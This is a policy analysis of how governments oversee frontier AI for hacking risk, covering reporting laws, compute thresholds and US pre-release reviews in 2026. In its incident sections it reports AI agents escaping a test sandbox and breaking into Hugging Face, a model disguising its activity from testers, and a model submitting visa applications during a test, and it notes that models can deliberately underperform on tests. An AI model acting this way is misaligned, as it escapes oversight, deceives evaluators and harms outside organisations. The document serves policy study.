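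The NCSC responded in the same way to AISI's Zero Energy results in a blog post by Peter Haigh on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as saying it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Networks that fall short of the government's security standards are most at risk. The NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

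The NCSC's advice was still demanding. It said organisations should disconnect anything that does not need internet access and update the rest within hours instead of days. They should take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside. Any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Harrow would struggle to follow most of this advice. The NCSC also expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027, which partly explains why it emphasises defences that work against any model.

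These agencies advise network owners and largely leave rules for AI developers to ministers and legislators, so their silence on oversight is weak evidence that they oppose it. But a politician who cites their warnings to support a licensing law is adding an argument that the agencies did not make.

Futurescot reports that Britain's NCSC and science department are also launching a "Cyber Shield" to counter the growing threat. It will use frontier AI to identify and respond to attacks on a national scale. Such a system needs early access to the best models, so a government that builds one has a reason to want developers to keep making them.

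All these policies start from much the same evidence about hacking ability. Each also depends on something that no hacking test can establish.

| Policy | Supporters | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen networks | Five Eyes agencies | Organisations can and will act in time |
| Build state-run AI defences | British government | AI can safely take action on systems that people are using |
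| Give defenders the best models first | Meserole, OpenAI | Safeguards hold, and defenders repair flaws before attackers use them |
| Oversee developers | Anderljung and colleagues | Officials can judge models well, and the state can reach most dangerous developers |
| Pause development worldwide | Anthropic | Rival states agree and can check one another |

A government can adopt several of these at once. Oversight could make the others work better, for example by giving the NCSC earlier notice of the attacks that networks will have to withstand. As the table also shows, higher scores on hacking tests are unlikely to end the disagreement on their own, because a model's skill at hacking will not persuade someone who doubts that officials can judge the model.

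### Comparison with biological weapons

People also argue for oversight because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The evidence for hacking ability is firmer, because testers can measure it directly. OpenAI had Astra attack real software in a laboratory, where testers could see whether an exploit worked. No responsible tester would let a model make a dangerous virus, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as predicting how mutations change a human protein. Astra fell short of the Critical threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI rated it High, the level below, as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

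The worst biological case, however, is much more severe than the worst cyber case. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of a model that could design new pathogens capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order their manufacture by itself. Software makers can often repair a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

In biology, the state can also intervene at points other than the model. An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. A hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so the model's developer may be one of the few businesses able to stop him. But every software maker has a legitimate reason to find and test flaws, while very few people need to design dangerous viruses. Strict limits on what a model may do are therefore easier to justify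 for biology. For hacking, the better case is for testing models early and giving trusted defenders access first.

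## Duties to report to government

A government that relies on voluntary reports learns only what developers choose to tell it, and a company that has just had an accident may prefer to say nothing. A reporting duty removes that choice. Its drafters have to decide who must report, what triggers a report, what it must contain, who receives it, how soon it is due, and what the penalty is for failing to send it.

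A duty to report can be useless if its trigger, sharing rules or deadline are poorly chosen. Suppose that a developer's agent, during a security test, breaks into Harrow Freight and copies its customer database. If the trigger is a billion dollars of damage, the developer need not report, because the entire company is worth far less. If the receiving office may share reports only with other officials, Harrow may never hear of the break-in. And if the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the break-in, the developer can avoid having to report by not checking its records.

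### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 applied to any "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One example it gives is a model that makes "powerful offensive cyber operations" possible by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. It could also qualify if it couldn't carry out an attack alone, since finding flaws for a human hacker also enables offensive operations.

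Nobody can tell before training whether a model will fit such a definition, so the order used a compute threshold pending better criteria from the Commerce Department. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, each a calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, but clusters run well below their theoretical maximum in practice, so a month is more realistic. From these reports, the government would learn who had trained a model above the threshold and who could soon do so.

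The order required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous behaviour. These had to include results on finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits. If the order had still been in force in 2026, OpenAI would have had to tell the government about GPT-6 Astra's results against a hardened browser.

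The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have to email the department if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

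President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Commerce had not yet finalized its rule. No federal duty has replaced it. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that this order did not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard", which the administration had planned to explore six months earlier.

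The order was easy to revoke because no legislature had passed it. Its legal basis also meant that Commerce had to justify the rule by the needs of the defence industry, such as whether arms makers could rely on frontier models, and could not base it simply on the danger to companies like Harrow.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, undergo outside audits, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom convened a group of experts to draw up principles for regulating frontier models, and Wiener then introduced a narrower bill,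 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Like SB 1047, it applies only to very large models, despite his objection to that earlier bill. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and has extra duties.

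Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reasons the incident qualifies.

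The law defines most of these duties using the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The law does not define "cyberattack".

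This wording covers only cyberattacks that are autonomous in the strict sense, so it leaves out most of what attackers are known to have done. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the victims and approved the main steps. Anthropic could argue that this was meaningful supervision, even if the operators spent only a few minutes on it for every few hours Claude worked. Executive Order 14110 did not have this gap, because it covered models that helped human attackers.

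The phrase "a single incident" creates another gap. Suppose a criminal's agent attacks 300 haulage companies and costs each $5 million. The total is $1.5 billion, but if each break-in counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. AI agents make it worthwhile to attack large numbers of small organisations, so many small losses are at least as likely as one very large one.

SB 53 also requires large developers to report even when nothing has gone wrong. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That duty could apply to a prototype a company never plans to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the summary covers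 only the company's own assessment, so it will omit any danger the company has overlooked.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can also face a penalty, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still drop a promise to pause training, as it did in February 2026, but it would have to explain why publicly.

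The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest "large" developer and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and kept the assessments of internal models from the public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. A start-up that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a start-up that fails to report.

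### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gaps. It is stricter about timing, requiring a developer to report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company that is still investigating can more easily argue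 that the period has not begun.

The reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which can make its own rules. Every two years, large developers must file a statement with this office identifying their owners and contact people, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without one. They also share the cost of running the office, which should help it hire people who understand the reports without competing with schools and hospitals for public money. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

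### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* compares the American thresholds with the European Union's, which is ten times lower. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

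Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Act's preamble lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks to consider. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's amendment of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left these duties in place.

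A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks they must always assess, and describes it as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including by making attacks easier for unskilled people or by automating the search for vulnerabilities. The code covers models that assist a criminal as well as models that attack alone.

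The code also sets deadlines for a first report, based on the harm. A developer has two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so its only deadline is the Act's vaguer "without undue delay".

| | Order 14110 and proposed rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
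|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or designation |
| Cyber harm covered | Enabling powerful offensive operations | Unsupervised attack, over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Same as California | Enabling large-scale sophisticated attacks |
| Deadline | 30 days to answer questions | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
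| Maximum fine | $10,000, or a year in prison | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked | In force | From January 2027 | In force |

### The incidents of summer 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not apply to the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake.

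The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, three of which require serious harm to have already happened. One covers injuries caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's parameters, another covers injuries caused by a model after its developer lost control of it, and the third covers catastrophic risks that have become a reality. The agents at Hugging Face ran code on the company's servers and copied private code repositories, but they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

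The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It comes closest to covering OpenAI's case because it does not require an injury. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, but breaking through a barrier is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI could dispute whether the escape raised the risk of a billion-dollar disaster. This part also excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but the exclusion would probably not have helped OpenAI, which was testing whether its models could write exploits.

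Anthropic's four incidents fit the definition even less well, because the company found no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5 did disguise its activity in AISI's test, but from people outside the company that made it. The law requires deception "against the frontier developer", and neither AISI nor a volunteer who maintains free software is a frontier developer.

New York's law would have had the same result if it had been in force. SB 1047 might have done better, because it required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, and it mentioned models that act without a user's request. A developer could still have disputed whether a particular break-in increased the risk enough. But the bill was aimed at warning signs, whereas most of SB 53's definition applies only after people have been hurt.

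In Europe, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events much better. The main doubt is whether the Act applied at all, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion is a strong defence for OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but a much weaker one for models already on sale in Europe, provided the breaches were serious enough.

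Under the revoked federal order, the government might have learned of the attack weeks or months after OpenAI did. If Commerce's proposed rule had been in force, OpenAI would have sent its quarterly notice by 15 July, five days before it discovered what its agents had done. Commerce would then have sent questions, which could cover any activity that raised national security concerns. If one of them had required OpenAI to disclose the attack, the department could have had an answer by mid-August. Otherwise, it might not have had one until November, following the October notice.

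The next table applies the incident-reporting deadlines to three of the cases, assuming all the laws had been in force and covered those cases.

| Case | Operator found out | Public found out | New York | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | 27 July | 29 July | 8 August |
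| Google | Late July at the latest | 18 September | By 3 August | By 5 August | By 15 August |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public sooner than California's deadline would have required, so the deadline would have added nothing in their cases. It would have made a difference for Google, which said nothing for at least seven weeks.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the way California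 implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

All these laws use training computation to decide which models to cover, although it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

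The 6 comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the model processes a token, plus about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. Training a dense model with 10¹² parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just under the American threshold, so the developer would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if the model could take over Harrow's network without help. It is also nine times the EU threshold.

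The developer could lose its exemption by training the model further. California and New York count reinforcement learning and other later changes, so another 10²⁵ operations, about 11% of the original training, would bring the model to the threshold. A developer could stay far below the threshold by using only some of the model's parameters for each token, as many recent models do. If this model used a tenth of them, its training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

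A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of skill every year, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could be made with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Distillation can reduce the computation further. The tests with larger token budgets also showed that users can get much better results from the same model after training.

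In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticised Commerce's reliance on computing thresholds. The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, such as the ability to complete a particular cyber range. It would cover a small but dangerous model and exclude a large one that is poor at hacking.

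A developer can't know before training whether its model will pass a capability test. It can estimate computation in advance from its budget, and an outsider can check the estimate against the size of the data centre. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, and to consider whether the definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour a definition based on computation. The results of capability tests also depend on the token budget and the testers' skill, some models can deliberately do badly without anyone noticing, and a company that wanted to avoid a duty to report might not test very hard.

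Legislators can set a compute threshold low if crossing it triggers only a report, because a harmless model caught by mistake then means only some paperwork for its developer, perhaps a few hundred hours a year by Commerce's estimate. If crossing it triggers a ban on release, the same mistake could keep a useful product off the market for months, so a measure as crude as compute is much harder to justify.

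A sensible law could use computation to determine which developers must run tests, and the test results to determine what they must report and how urgently. The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can extend its rules to models below its computation threshold. Executive Order 14110 similarly combined a definition based on capability with a temporary threshold based on computation. California requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, so two companies may reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

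### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Governments can also demand information without an AI-specific law. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

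The FTC is using the power Congress gave it in 1938 to investigate "unfair or deceptive" business practices. This power has no compute threshold and no $1 billion minimum for damage, so the FTC can ask about incidents that SB 53 left out. It can also require internal documents and sworn answers instead of the company's own short statement.

An FTC inquiry is still a poor substitute for a reporting duty. The FTC has to know that something is wrong before it can ask, and it began this inquiry in the summer, when the companies and the press were already making the incidents public. The inquiry is also limited to consumer deception, so it may catch a company that exaggerated its safeguards but miss one that described a dangerous test honestly. The FTC also chooses its targets, so companies can't predict what they will have to hand over. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs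 and force changes to the design of its models.

### What officials can do with a report

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no power to demand more information, inspect a laboratory or stop a test. The office is best known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, though it also houses the state's cyber security centre. If OpenAI had reported in May that agents in training had built a message board and that some had reached the internet, an expert might have asked whether the company was running hacking tests on the same systems, but SB 53 would not have let the office compel an answer.

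The AI Office in Brussels has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ultimately restrict the model or take it off the European market. These powers make the same report more useful to the AI Office, provided it has staff who know when to use them. New York's office falls somewhere between the two, since it will have its own income and can make rules.

Reports can be useful even to a weak agency. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that conceals a danger in a report takes a legal risk that it would not take by staying silent. Legislators can also use a series of reports to see whether accidents are becoming more common. For this purpose, California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027 and New York from 2028. The totals will be of little use if incidents are defined so narrowly that companies have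 nothing to report.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic's search, so disclosure was most useful to other developers. A confidential report to California might not have had this effect. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention rival developers, testing contractors or victims. New York's law also provides for sharing reports only with other government bodies.

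Confidentiality is useful because a report may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, but a warning can leave out such details. An agency could tell every developer that a contractor's test had an open internet connection without revealing which company had the accident or how its agents got in. The agency wouldn't need to be able to evaluate a frontier model itself, since the developers would do the checking.

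## Government review before release

In a pre-release review, officials test a model themselves while there is still time to strengthen its safeguards or delay its launch. They may learn things the developer does not know, which they could not learn from a developer's report. During 2026 the US government reviewed leading models from at least three companies. It has not published the rules for these reviews, and no law requires developers to take part.

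### How a review works, and how it can fail

Officials need access to a model before its release to test whether criminals could use it to break into companies. The developer can let them use the model on its own servers or give them a copy of its parameters. A copy lets officials test in private, but it gives thieves and foreign spies a second place to steal the model from. Access through the developer's servers is safer, although the developer can watch the tests and someone with a stolen password could still use a version without safeguards. News of a review can also leak. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that when OpenAI confirmed the restricted launch of its GPT-5.6 models in June, the press already knew about it.

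The reviewers then test the model with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who stole it or got round its restrictions. Thirty days is not long for this. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run on AISI's hardest range, so 12 runs in sequence would take about three weeks. Running them all at once would take a few days, and the computing would cost only about $5,000 at $429 a run. But each run needs its own copy of the range, and someone has to check what the agent did. AISI spent five months on that range, so reviewers have to start building ranges before a model arrives.

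A dangerous model can look safe if testers give it too little help or computing power. In tests by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser, but it never beat a fully hardened target in Irregular's more limited tests. A government that had copied Irregular's set-up might have underestimated Astra's abilities.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows whether ordinary customers could misuse it, but finding no successful jailbreak doesn't prove that they can't. If reviewers try 300 jailbreaks and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

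Reviewers then have to compare the test results with a threshold. Suppose the rule covers any model that completes a certain cyber range in at least three of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would escape the rule by chance in about 38% of reviews. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't show whether the range is a good measure of danger.

Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on the tests and attackers from learning from the solutions. But it also means that only the reviewers can judge the results. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the test is faulty, and the public can't tell whether officials have favoured one company. Officials could keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of runs, the token budget and the success rate. They could also let an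 allied body such as AISI repeat the test.

A developer can ignore reviewers who only have the power to advise, but if reviewers decide whether a model is released, their mistakes can keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through with official approval. Either way, the reviewers and the developer need to agree on which later changes to the model or its safeguards require another test.

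Even a thorough review before release comes too late if the company already uses the model internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made this point in a letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others also signed. After the summer's break-ins, the signatories asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

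### The change in Washington after Mythos

For months the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and its main effort on the subject was to override state AI safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, gives the same account with less sympathy for Anthropic. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him saying that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington with "a cyber weapon called Mythos" and "got everyone really worried". Sacks conceded there was some truth in the warning.

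Some officials began to speak of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners. Industry representatives objected that such a long review would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports. Some wanted 14 days instead. The White House called off the signing on 21 May, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

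Autonomous hacking was an explicit reason for the White House order. A one-page summary of the order on the House Republican Policy Committee's website warns that models can "autonomously identify previously unknown vulnerabilities", build working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. Officials had accepted that models have this ability, which is the first premise of the case for oversight, six months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

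### The order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of the White House order gave a group of departments, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department. The process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

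Within the same 60 days, the departments had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
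- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order places the 30 days before release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order also states that Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

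Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created a licensing scheme by order because courts would strike down a scheme not based on a statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order as groundwork for such a scheme, since a mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous. These views are compatible because the order provides a way to measure models, though Congress would have to authorize the government to act on the results.

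Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. It set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse is meant to address a problem seen in Project Glasswing, where AI found flaws much faster than people could repair them. The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It requires prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone used AI to break into a computer.

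The order does not penalize a developer that stays out of the framework. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that such a company may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner.

### Three restricted models

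OpenAI agreed within days to take part, Dent (2026) reported on 5 June in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. The framework did not yet exist, but the government soon restricted three models without it.

Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month and took both offline a few days later to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. It presumably shut out all users because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign. On 26 June, two weeks after what AsiaOne calls an effective ban by the Commerce Department, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two.

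The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

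The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become compulsory approval in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote one of the bills on frontier AI, complained that officials were deciding who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable.

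These events are consistent with the clause against licensing, because the government relied on a directive about foreign users in one case and a request in the other. Both companies had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and even without a formal veto, a government can stop a release if the developer doesn't want to contest the decision. But developers can't predict when it will do so, and nobody has to explain the decision.

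Two weeks after the restriction on Sol began, it was one of the two models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face. Officials had been vetting Sol's customers, but the breakout happened during a test inside OpenAI. Other evidence makes the case for the restriction look weak in hindsight. OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and the model later failed every run on Zero Energy.

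### The August framework

The departments finished the framework on time, at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps had already begun. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the government was asking companies to review the framework. The government did not ask the public to review it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many of the details were confidential.

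Two months later the text was still unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". After the events of June, that fairly describes the pressure on the largest developers, though a smaller company with no federal business would have less to lose by refusing.

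*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the government had used the reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which is a larger role than planned. The May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, and the signed order only added the department to the list of those to consult. One clear advantage of the change is that the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, no longer handles the day-to-day work, though it still decides which models count as covered.

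The Commerce Department may not have enough staff to review models before release. Its testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million, less than a sixth of AISI's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed requirement for such reviews would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the agency would have to keep pace with every frontier release.

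The benefits of the American reviews are hard to judge because the government has not published how long they took, what the reviewers tried, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. AISI, by contrast, has published its success rates, costs and configuration mistakes, so others can challenge its conclusions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies and chose self-regulation over new rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

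On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, so they should arrive in February 2027.

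The task force's first action concerned an incident that did not involve a cyberattack. A State Department spokesman said one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October the task force was telling companies to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No federal statute sets a specific penalty for failing to report them, but the FTC's involvement may give the demand some force because the agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

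In early December, the task force agreed on dates with the six companies, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX is now listed in place of its AI business, xAI.

| Step each company has agreed to take | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
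| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring in basic company standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | January 2027 |

The dates make the September pledges easier to check, since it will be clear in January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can release a model before its auditor has looked at it. This kind of audit checks how a company manages safety in general, so it can't replace a test of what a new model can do.

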